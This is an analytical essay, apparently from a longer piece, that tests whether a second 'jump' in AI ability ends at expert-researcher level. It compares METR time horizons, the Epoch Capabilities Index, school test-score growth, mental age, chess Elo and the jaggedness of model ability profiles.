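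We can use horizons to calculate where a second jump would end. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, according to emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, an account of METR's original 2025 paper. A common round figure for GPT-4 is five minutes, which is 150 times as long. Multiplying by 150 again gives 12.5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian, who recalculated the horizons from METR's public data, give GPT-4 four minutes. The factor is then 120, and the second jump ends at eight hours.

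METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* currently lists a horizon of 719 minutes, or just under 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. So if the time horizon is the right measure and ratios are the right way to compare jumps, models had roughly completed the second jump almost two years before Aschenbrenner's deadline.

The sum is less reliable than it looks because it combines two versions of the measurement. METR has since changed its set of tasks and has not tested GPT-2 on the new one. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that testing old models such as GPT-2 would require significant changes to the software that lets models use tools. *METR Benchmarking* recounts that METR also corrected its figure for Opus 4.6 in March, from about 14.5 hours to about 12.

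Long horizons are especially uncertain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using in May 2026. People had been timed on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR used estimates for the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and says not to take the central figure literally. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) discusses a correction that might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

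Still, Opus 4.6 could clearly do some very long tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra notes that METR had 19 software tasks it thought would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

Newer models have gone further. On 20 November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week (40 hours), more than three times the 12.5-hour endpoint.

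### Equal multiples that are not equal steps

The calculation treats every tenfold increase in the horizon as a step of the same size. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They let the data determine how a task's difficulty for a model depends on the logarithm of human time, instead of assuming a straight line. Difficulty rose in roughly a straight line over most of the range, but hardly rose at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

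The second jump covers more of the flat stretch than the first. On a logarithmic scale, the range from 5 to 30 minutes makes up more than a third of the second jump, which runs from 5 minutes to 12.5 hours, while the range from 2 to 5 minutes makes up less than a fifth of the first, which runs from 2 seconds to 5 minutes. If their curve is right, the second jump was probably smaller in difficulty, although the two are equal as ratios.

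GPT-4's horizon falls inside the flat stretch, and the endpoint is very sensitive to it, because the second jump ends at GPT-4's horizon squared, divided by GPT-2's horizon. Nguyen and Fithian find little difference, on tasks of any length, between the success rates of a model with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon. But using 15 minutes instead of 4 for GPT-4's horizon moves the endpoint from 8 hours to about 112, or nearly three working weeks. This fourteenfold change is awkward for the calculation because it comes from such a small difference in performance.

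### Hours or logarithms of hours

People often take the exponential curve in METR's chart to show that AI ability grows exponentially. They are treating the time horizon itself as the measure of ability, so the size of a jump would be the difference in hours between the two models' horizons.

This has strange consequences. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of 719 minutes. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so this one update would count as a greater advance than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would be only about five minutes, and a second jump of the same size would have ended at about ten minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed that in early 2025, with a horizon of 50 minutes.

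Some of this is due to the wide confidence interval for Opus 4.6, but any exponential curve eventually produces the same result, because each doubling of the horizon adds as much as its entire previous length.

Taking logarithms removes the absurdity, and it also makes sense independently, because the time people need for a task seems to grow much faster than its difficulty. Someone might copy out a sentence in ten seconds, write a good letter in twenty minutes and write a good novel in two years of full-time work. The novel takes over a million times as long as the sentence, but nobody thinks a novelist is a million times better at writing than someone who can copy a sentence. The exponential curve may therefore reflect how human working time relates to difficulty, while the models improve at a steadier rate.

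The scores on METR's tasks are consistent with this. The tasks take from a few seconds to about 30 hours, a range of roughly 15 doublings. If they were spread evenly over that range, each doubling of the time horizon would mean solving about another 7% of the tasks. The same results could then be plotted as a straight line of scores or a steep curve of hours. The gradual rise in ECI and the steep rise in time horizon may therefore be nearly the same trend on two different scales.

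But choosing logarithms because the result seems sensible is a judgement about ability, not something that was measured. One could also argue for comparing jumps in hours, since employers pay for work by the hour and a model that can do longer tasks can replace more of it. That would measure economic value, and it would need evidence that value rises in proportion to the horizon.

One could go further and argue that AI ability has no good vertical axis at all. To measure it, we have to infer a skill from a test score, and then infer what people mean by ability from that skill. Loose connections are enough for ranking, since a cook who knows more recipes is probably a better cook. But comparing distances requires connections that are close to laws of nature, and learning a second hundred recipes surely doesn't improve anyone's cooking as much as learning the first hundred did. Stanford AIMS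 Lab's *AI Measurement Science* makes a similar criticism, that people often design AI benchmarks without formal notions of validity or calibration.

People also design new benchmarks to distinguish between current models, and since 2024 many of these have tested reasoning, which newer models are trained to do well. This could make steady progress look like acceleration on both the ECI and the time horizon. The same distortion may explain why both show a faster pace after 2024, so their agreement may not be independent evidence that progress sped up.

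This argument seems right about distances, and that is enough to undermine "another jump of the same size" as a claim about ability in general, though it doesn't make the measurements useless.

### What the trends are still good for

A forecaster usually wants to know when models will reach a particular point, and that doesn't require the steps along the way to be equal. Suppose the point is a time horizon of one working month, which can be expressed as 167 hours, as the logarithm of that figure, or as the corresponding ECI value. A given trend line reaches it on the same date in each case, because relabelling the axis moves the line and the target together.

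This does require a trend regular enough to extend. METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves for models released from 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fitted far better than the other two. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested whether errors in the human times could explain the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, though a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A forecaster can tolerate a shift of that size because it equals only 1.2 doublings.

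Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend either. They estimated each model's ability directly from its successes and failures, without converting it into hours, and after rescaling, the results were almost identical to METR's. On their scale, equal gains in ability multiply the odds of success by the same factor on every task. This makes it a real interval scale for tasks like METR's, so someone who cares only about such tasks can defensibly call two jumps the same size.

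The case for the ECI is similar. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, uses the scores to make simple forecasts and look for sudden accelerations, and finds that its estimates of algorithmic progress agree with earlier work. The index can follow progress for longer than any individual benchmark, because a benchmark stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI still describes the index as "just an early attempt in stitching AI benchmarks together" in *Capabilities index*.

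Extending a trend beyond the tasks that support it is riskier. Nguyen and Fithian point out that tasks longer than 30 hours may not follow the straight-line relationship, because the curve could turn flat again or become unusually steep. They also cite work in which the time a task takes humans was a poor predictor of success, both on understanding videos and on a broad range of economically useful tasks. In those cases, a one-month horizon is a poor guide to which tasks a model can do.

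### Where on the scale a researcher would be

Even if everyone agreed to measure both jumps by the logarithm of the time horizon, and accepted that the second jump ends at 12.5 hours, it would still be an open question whether 12.5 hours is enough for an automated AI researcher, and knowing the size of the first jump doesn't help answer it.

METR gives three reasons why even an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do everyone's job. Its human times come from people who are new to the task, and someone who knows the project would be much faster. The tasks cover only a few technical fields. They also have clear instructions and answers that a program can check, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to score. The November update included tasks closer to research, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026)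 reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. A high ECI score doesn't mean a model can do a job either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that the two models at the top of the index fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

The shortest task length that forecasters commonly use as a threshold is one month. METR's original trend, if extended, would reach tasks of that length between 2027 and 2031, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). A month-long project is a natural milestone because it is long enough to include false starts and changes of plan, but many research projects take much longer.

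The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has used much higher marks in its model for what it calls an *Automated Coder*, the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April Daniel Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he thought this would require from three years to one, at an 80% success rate, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That model's own horizon was 12 hours, and such a large revision in response to it suggests how little anyone knows about where the mark should be. An Automated Coder is still less than an automated researcher, who also has to choose what to work on.

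If the horizon doubles every *d* months, moving from one of these marks to another *k* times as long takes *d* × log₂(*k*) months. The table starts from a horizon of one 40-hour working week in November 2026, at 50% success, and counts a working year as 2,000 hours. Faisal reports a recent doubling time of 3.6 months, compared with about seven months in METR's original trend. The last row is an extreme case for comparison.

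| Horizon required | Doublings from one week | Date if doubling takes 3.6 months | Date if it takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 2.1 | mid-2027 | early 2028 |
| One year | 5.6 | mid-2028 | early 2030 |
| Three years | 7.2 | early 2029 | early 2031 |
| One hundred years | 12.3 | mid-2030 | early 2034 |

At the recent pace, models reach the one-month mark before Aschenbrenner's deadline at the end of 2027 and the one-year mark about seven months after it. Moving the requirement from a month to three years delays the date by about a year and a half at the fast pace, and by three years at the slow one. That delay is modest for a 36-fold difference in the requirement because the growth is exponential, and it stays modest only as long as that growth continues. But Kokotajlo's marks require 80% success, and a model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, so models would reach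 those marks later than the table shows.

The second jump ended at a horizon of about 12.5 hours. Another 150-fold increase would bring it to 1,875 hours, which is close to a working year. If an automated researcher needs a horizon of a working year, even at 50% success, Aschenbrenner's argument was one jump short. If a working month is enough, the second jump fell short by a factor of about 13, or fewer than four doublings.

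The length of the horizon also depends on whose tasks it describes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from the ECI with the figures that OpenAI and Google have published for their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam acknowledges weaknesses in the comparison, including that some of the internal tasks may be impossible and that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies. If the gap is real, it equals about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. That is as large as the difference between requiring a one-month horizon and requiring a three-year horizon.

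By August the AI Futures forecasters had come to see the threshold as a serious weakness of their method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that it is unclear what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite horizon does. If none does, a horizon that keeps doubling at a steady rate will never reach the threshold, and the method gives a date only if growth speeds up enough for the horizon to become infinite. People disagree strongly about whether to expect that. The forecasters therefore added two other ways of setting the threshold, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other, which they prefer, on how much AI speeds up the companies' software engineers.

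In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their dates again. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts that a *Superhuman AI Researcher* will probably arrive in 2027. This means roughly that a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. The date is close to Aschenbrenner's, but for a more demanding system. They changed their forecast because METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. They did not reach the new date by extending a jump in ability.

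## How far a strong student is from a researcher

Aschenbrenner measures his jumps in stages of school rather than hours or index points. The advantage of his scale over the others is that we know where researchers belong on it, because every researcher was once a high-schooler. Even if his labels are accurate and models develop the way people do, premise 4's claim that the same gain again would turn a smart high-schooler into an expert depends on how we space the stages.

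### Counting in years

The simplest method is to count years. There are thirteen years between ages 4 and 17, and thirteen more lead to age 30. By then, a smart 17-year-old can easily have become a capable engineer, or have finished a PhD and done a few years of research, so the count fits the forecast well.

But counting years assumes that a year at age 25 is equal to a year at age 5, which is the kind of claim premise 4 has to establish. We could instead compare ages by their ratio, as Aschenbrenner does with computation. Seventeen is 4.25 times four, so an equal jump from 17 would end at about 72. Getting older also doesn't make someone a researcher, since a smart 17-year-old might become an accountant.

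### Counting in test scores

Another method is to measure how much children learn in a year. In *Empirical Benchmarks for Interpreting Effect Sizes in Research* (2007), Hill, Bloom and colleagues did this with seven reading tests and six mathematics tests that publishers had tried out on national samples of American students. They expressed each year's gain in standard deviations, the usual unit for how much students in the same grade differ.

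Students' yearly gains shrink steeply as they move through school. In reading, the average student gains 1.52 standard deviations between the end of kindergarten and the end of first grade, 0.97 the next year, 0.32 in sixth grade, and 0.06 in the last year of high school. In mathematics, the yearly gain falls from 1.14 to 0.01. The margin of error on both final figures is 0.11, so the true gain in the last year could be zero in either subject.

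The gains from kindergarten to graduation add up to about 5.3 standard deviations in reading and 5.8 in mathematics. (The true total from age 4 is larger, since these tests start at about age 6.) If scores follow a bell curve, only about one person in 20 million would do as well as an average graduate who gained another 5.3 standard deviations. That is a few hundred people in the world. GPT-4 started higher, near the 90th percentile on the SAT, or about 1.3 standard deviations above average. The same gain from there would lead to a score that roughly one person in 50 billion would reach, and only about eight billion people are alive. On this scale, the second jump would end beyond expert level, above everyone alive.

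At the pace of the last school year, a student would need about 90 years to gain another 5.3 standard deviations in reading and almost 600 years to gain another 5.8 in mathematics. Thirteen more years would make the student a young professional, but would fall far short of repeating the earlier gain, which no one has ever done.

Hill and colleagues warn that the upper-grade figures may partly reflect a mismatch between what schools teach and what the tests cover, and that students who drop out change the sample. A bigger problem with using the tests for premise 4 is that they don't cover most of what a strong student learns on the way to becoming a researcher. A physicist of 30 knows a great deal that she didn't know at 17, but she would probably do only slightly better on a school reading test. Measured this way, the gap between a strong student and a researcher looks very small.

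One test Aschenbrenner cites, GPQA, goes well beyond school, with PhD-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. PhDs in other sciences barely beat chance on it, even with Google and half an hour or more, while PhDs in the right field get about 80%. In 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus got about 60%. So models he rated no better than a smart high-schooler were already most of the way from guessing to the specialists' score, even though they couldn't do a scientist's job.

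### Mental age

The French psychologist Alfred Binet introduced the idea of *mental age* in the early twentieth century for his tests of schoolchildren. A child who does as well as the average eight-year-old has a mental age of eight, however old she is. Calling GPT-2 a preschooler amounts to giving it a mental age of about four.

In *The Mental Age Concept* (1926), the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone called mental age a failure as a concept. His first point was that people used the term in two senses. The mental age for a score could mean the age at which that score is average or the average age of the people who get that score. These definitions give different numbers. Similarly, if six-footers weigh 190 pounds on average, people who weigh 190 pounds still average less than six feet, because many of them are shorter and stouter.

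Neither sense works for adults. Average scores on the tests of the time stopped rising in the late teens, perhaps at 16, so 40-year-olds did no better than 16-year-olds. In the first sense, an average adult has a mental age of 16 and also of 40, and someone who does better than the average adult has no mental age, because no age group averages that high. In the second sense, people of every age from the teens up get an average adult's score, so their mean age depends largely on how many people of each age the tester included. Thurstone proposed giving each person's percentile among people of the same age instead.

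This is a problem for premise 4, because age stops being a useful measure of ability at about the level where Aschenbrenner places GPT-4. Above that level he switches to "PhDs" and "experts", which describe training and standing among adults. Percentiles don't solve the problem either. Nearly every adult outscores a preschooler, and a smart high-schooler outscores perhaps 90% of adults, so the first jump covered about 90 percentile points and left only about ten for the second.

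### Joining tests for different ages

Test designers still need to measure growth, but a seven-year-old and a sixteen-year-old can't sensibly take the same test. They usually put some of the same questions in the tests for neighbouring grades and use the answers to link the tests into one *vertical scale*. The Epoch Capabilities Index links easy and hard benchmarks in a similar way.

How much children seem to grow depends on how the designers join the tests for different grades into one scale. *The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations* compares eight scales built from the same answers to reading tests, which Colorado students in grades 3 to 7 took between 2003 and 2006. The scales differed in the statistical model, the linking method and the method of estimating each student's ability, and these choices stretched or compressed the growth between grades. The choice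 of shared questions also affects the result. In *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling*, Student, Briggs and Davis (2025) found that yearly growth on mathematics tests for the same grades looked much larger when the shared questions came from the higher grade's material, which the younger students had presumably not covered yet.

American schools also use *grade equivalents*, which are similar to mental age. A score of 7 means doing as well as the average seventh-grader, so the average student gains one unit a year by definition. *Grade equivalent and IRT Representations of Growth* shows that if real growth slows with age while the spread of ability within each grade stays the same, the spread of grade equivalents widens from grade to grade. The same happens if we convert height into years of growth, because a few centimetres correspond to several years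 of growth once teenagers have nearly stopped growing.

All eight Colorado scales did show growth slowing as students get older. If that pattern continues through the end of school, a model that repeated the whole gain from preschool to graduation would advance further than a person does in thirteen more years, though the tests can't show how much further.

### How much adults differ

Beyond high-school level, premise 4 depends on how much adults differ in intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of advanced AI, thinks they hardly differ. In *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he draws a scale of intelligence with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, and much more room to the right. He puts the idiot and Einstein almost side by side because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a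 cerebellum, and Einstein has at most some minor genetic "engine tweaks". The philosopher Nick Bostrom agrees in his book *Superintelligence* that a dumb and a clever person have "nearly indistinguishable minds". If they are right, a model that has caught up with a high-schooler has almost caught up with Einstein, and another large jump will take it far past both.

The computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's diagram in 2006 and told him that Einstein should be "way off on the right". I think the anatomy shows less than Yudkowsky supposes, at least for Aschenbrenner's purposes. A four-year-old also has a prefrontal cortex, and a preschooler's brain has almost the same design as a high-schooler's. The anatomy therefore gives no reason to think that a high-schooler is closer to a researcher than a preschooler is to a high-schooler.

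AI Impacts, a website that collects evidence about the pace of AI, also rejects the inference from similar brains to similar abilities in *The range of human intelligence*. Every generation of people carries new harmful mutations, so small genetic differences could produce large differences in ability, just as breaking one random part can ruin a machine. But a machine that can be ruined this way isn't necessarily easy to design or improve. AI Impacts cautions that we would see such differences in ability whether or not intelligence is hard to build, so they are little evidence of how fast AI will progress.

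Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) tries to reconcile the two views with a "zoological IQ", on which a mouse scores 10, a chimp 20, a village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The numbers are invented, but they show how people can be far above other animals and also far apart from each other. A program that took five years to match a chimp would need another 45 to match Einstein at the same pace.

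### Fifty times as many papers

Researchers differ in how much they produce. In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted the papers of 6,891 chemistry authors. Black (2004), in *Lotka's law*, states the pattern he found as a rule that the number of authors with *n* papers is often close to 1/*n*² of the number with one. For every hundred authors with a single paper, about 25 have two and one has ten. Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, found that some researchers published at least fifty times as fast as others, a far wider gap than between people's speeds in running a mile.

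This looks like strong evidence for a wide human range, but Shockley's own explanation also fits a narrow one. *Productivity of a Scientist*, a chapter of the book *The Science of Science*, sets out his model. To publish a paper, a researcher has to clear eight hurdles: find a good problem, make progress on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop and write up, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper, and revise it. If *p*₁ to *p*₈ are the chances of clearing each one, the rate of publication *N* is proportional to their product:

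*N* ∝ *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₈

Someone who is twice as good at three of the hurdles publishes eight times as much, and being 63% better at all eight is enough to publish fifty times as much, since 1.63⁸ is about 50. A 63% difference between people is ordinary. The psychologist David Wechsler reported in 1935 that, on abilities that have a true zero, the best of a thousand people often do only two or three times as well as the worst.

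If models face similar hurdles, a modest improvement at every step could turn a mediocre researcher into a very productive one. But a near-zero chance of success at any step keeps the overall chance near zero, so a model that can't find a good problem gains little from writing twice as well. Papers are also a crude measure of ability, because some laboratory technicians are listed as authors on hundreds. 80,000 Hours, which reviewed the research across several fields in *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), considers such differences important but "often oversold".

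### How long machines took

In most of the cases AI Impacts has studied, programs took decades to go from playing like a beginner to playing like a champion, longer than we would expect if the range of human ability were narrow.

| Task | Stretch of the human range | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any human | About 49 |
| Go | Beginner to better than any human | Over 30 |
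| Draughts | Beginner to better than any human | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 |
| Classifying photographs (ImageNet) | Untrained person to trained person | 3 |

Chess has the best records because players have Elo ratings. Each 400-point advantage multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the crossing from 1957, when a program reached about 800, to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902, above the highest human rating of 2882. The early figures come from a chart without sources, so the starting date is rough.

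Premise 4 works surprisingly well on the chess Elo scale. A beginner is at about 800, an average player at 1500 and a professional at 2200. So a program that improved from beginner to average, and then made the same gain again, would play like a professional. A third gain of that size would take it just past the best human ever.

The 49 years are also less discouraging than they look, because computing power grew slowly for most of them. Aschenbrenner puts growth under Moore's law, the long trend towards denser computer chips, at 1 to 1.5 OOMs per decade, or about five to seven OOMs over 49 years. Chess programs therefore went from beginner to superhuman with about one of his jumps in hardware, or more than one jump in total if we include better algorithms. He expects a jump of that size to take four years.

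A new method can also shorten the time AI takes to cross the top of the human range. According to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), programs were better than beginners by 1987 and passed the best human in 2017. But Slate Star Codex recalls that as late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in an even game. The following March, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. Programs had gone from the level of a weak professional to that of a champion in about six months.

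### Mathematics since GPT-4

Language models have gone from student to expert in at least one academic field. In 2021 the best models solved about 5% of the MATH competition problems, according to Aschenbrenner. A year later they solved 50%, about the same as GPT-4 in early 2023, and by mid-2024 over 90%. Developers then needed harder tests, such as FrontierMath, a set of problems that mathematicians wrote for the purpose. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) reports that models reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026. Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, had predicted 32% by the end of the year.

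On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). Mathematicians had failed since 1859 to prove the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

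In less than four years, AI went from middling results in school competitions to helping prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics. A talented student usually needs about a decade to become a research mathematician, and most research mathematicians never settle a famous problem. In mathematics, then, the gap between strong student and expert did not delay Aschenbrenner's schedule. Anyone who thinks AI will always need decades to reach the level of human experts has to explain why mathematics was different.

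The proof doesn't show how much of this Claude could have done alone. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. It also doesn't show that a second jump was the amount required. The leading companies no longer publish the figures needed to work out their models' effective compute, so models may have gone from student to expert with less than five OOMs, or with more.

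AI might progress faster in mathematics than in other fields because a computer can check a formal proof or a numerical answer with little computation. Developers can therefore set a model huge numbers of problems and train it on the attempts that succeed. Chess and Go offer equally clear feedback, since every game has a result, but for decades most programs learned little from it. Mathematics in the 2020s had clear feedback, general learning methods and very fast growth in computation all at once.

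Progress has been slower in driving. A 2017 Slate Star Codex post reported the impression that self-driving cars had been stuck for a while between the worst human drivers and the best. Most adults can learn to drive in a few months, so the time people take to learn a skill is evidently a poor guide to how long machines will take.

Some parts of AI research can be checked quickly. A program either runs or crashes, and a new training method either lowers the loss in a small experiment or doesn't, so models can practise these parts of the job much as they practise mathematics. But a method that works in a small experiment may fail in a large one, and finding out can take weeks and a lot of expensive computation. Models therefore get far fewer chances to learn from results like that than from proofs.

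## Whether models fit on a human scale of ability

People who can help prove a famous conjecture can usually learn to drive in a few months. AI has progressed quickly at mathematics and slowly at driving, so it is gaining abilities in a different order from people. This is a problem for the school-age labels however far apart the stages are, because if no human stage describes a model, the next stage up can't describe its successor.

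### What comes with an age

A teacher can plan a lesson for ten-year-olds before meeting them because nearly all of them can follow a story, do simple sums, remember yesterday's lesson and find their way to the playground. Some are ahead in one subject and behind in another, but children gain these abilities at similar enough ages that a child's age predicts most of them.

The objection can be made exact by writing someone's abilities as a list of numbers, *a* = (*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ), one for each ability. As children grow, the numbers rise together, and a typical child of age *t* has a list close to some standard list *c*(*t*). A model with the list *m* is at stage *t* if *m* is close to *c*(*t*), and at no stage if *m* isn't close to *c*(*t*) for any age. In that case Premise 4, which starts from a smart high-schooler and adds the same gain again, has no starting point.

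GPT-4's generation of models had very uneven abilities. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2023 and 2024 on parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, on which the average adult scores 100 and the standard deviation is 15. GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, scored 136 on verbal comprehension, the 99th percentile, and got the top score of 150 on working memory. It scored 50 on perceptual reasoning, which uses pictures, and fewer than one adult in a thousand scores that low.

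The last two scores exaggerate the contrast. In the memory tests, a person has to hold a string of digits in mind, but the digits stay in the model's prompt, so repeating them is closer to copying. A blind high-schooler would also fail the picture tests, so failing them doesn't rule out high-school-level ability. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues then gave Google's Gemini models algebra puzzles in matching word and picture versions. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62% of them in words and 28% in pictures, which suggests that much of its trouble was with seeing rather than reasoning.

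But the blind student has almost every other ability we expect of a student. She remembers last week and learns from it, which GPT-4 didn't do. No stage of childhood combines a vocabulary in the top 5% of adults with an inability to learn anything new from one day to the next.

### One number for people and one for models

Despite such profiles, a single number summarises models surprisingly well. The idea comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. He proposed that a *general factor*, usually written *g*, lies behind the pattern. Statisticians find such a factor by looking for the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between people as possible. With *K* tests, and the same correlation *r* between every pair of them, its share of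 the variation is

(1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) / *K*.

A single factor accounts for 20% of the variation in scores on five unrelated tests, no more than any one test would, and 60% if the tests have correlations of 0.5. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer 2026) reports that the general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation among people. That is why "smart" is a useful word for a person, although it leaves out about half of how people differ.

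The share is larger among models. Ilić and Gignac reported 66% in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and Krakauer found 90% for 19 models on five. Because of these correlations, Epoch AI can combine 41 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), without losing much information about how the models compare.

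The high figures don't show that models have more general intelligence than people. In a school with pupils aged 4 to 17, shoe size would correlate strongly with vocabulary, because both increase with age. Release date has a similar effect on models, because newer models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time, the factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. Models also learn from overlapping text, and many benchmarks test much the same thing. Ilić and Gignac suspected that their figure was inflated because their benchmarks were similar, and they declined to call their factor "artificial general intelligence".

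### Two lines that point in different directions

Aschenbrenner's graph puts people and models on a single scale, which is only valid if models differ from each other along the same factor as people do. The strength of each factor doesn't show whether the two are the same.

A general factor reflects only abilities that vary within the group being tested. The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation, point out that this kind of analysis therefore misses abilities that most models share or most lack. Nearly every healthy adult can remember what happened last week, so including this in an intelligence test would do little to distinguish people. No model in 2024 could do it without outside help, so adding it to a benchmark index would have done little to distinguish models either. Both scales could therefore miss one of the largest differences between people and models.

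Tasks can also rank differently in difficulty on the two lines. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind preprint by Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), gives scores for people and models on two tests. One is the AIME, a 15-question mathematics contest for strong high-school students, and the other is the first set of ARC puzzles, which use coloured grids.

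| | AIME 2025 | ARC |
|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 42% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95% | 75% |

On an index like Epoch's, a test-taker gets more than half marks on a benchmark exactly when their capability *C* is above the benchmark's difficulty *D*. If we treat the average person as one test-taker, the first row requires

*D*(ARC) < *C*(people) < *D*(AIME)

and the second requires

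*D*(AIME) < *C*(Gemini 2.5 Pro) < *D*(ARC).

These can't both be true, because the first makes the AIME harder than ARC and the second makes it easier. Relabelling the scale doesn't help, since the conflict is about order, not distance. People and Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore don't fit on even an ordinal scale that covers both tests. The conflict would be greater with ordinary adults, who would do much worse on the AIME than the students behind the human average, all of whom had qualified for the contest.

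The third row has no such conflict. Gemini 3 Pro scored more than half marks on both tests, so we can place it above people and above the difficulty of both tests. A single line can't represent the results while a model is ahead of people on some tests and behind on others, but it can again once the model is ahead on all of them.

Within one kind of task, what is hard for people matches what is hard for models more closely. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that, given a good measure of difficulty, people and models tend to fail at the same questions. Long additions are harder than short ones for both, and METR found that models fail more often at software tasks that take people longer. But we can't tell from this how a model's ability at addition will compare with its ability at programming.

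General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* adds human baselines to the scale behind the ECI. This is a reasonable way to show roughly how models compare with people on average. But when the order of difficulty of the tests differs between people and models, such a scale must be wrong about some tests, and the choice of benchmarks determines whether people or models rank higher.

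The general factor may also explain less of the variation among newer models. Krakauer split the models by release date and looked at four benchmarks. The general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for the next six months, and 64% after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. This decline would be consistent with companies increasingly specialising. But the last group contains only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm the change.

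### Measuring a whole profile

If one number leaves out too much, an alternative is to report the profile itself. Morris and colleagues propose comparing a model with people on each task separately. Their score for a task is

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

where *x* is the model's result, *μ* the human average and *σ* the human standard deviation. They cap the score at 3 in both directions, so that a task at which models are vastly superhuman doesn't swamp the rest. The *jaggedness index* *J* is then the standard deviation of the model's scores across tasks. A model that is equally far above or below people at everything has an index of zero.

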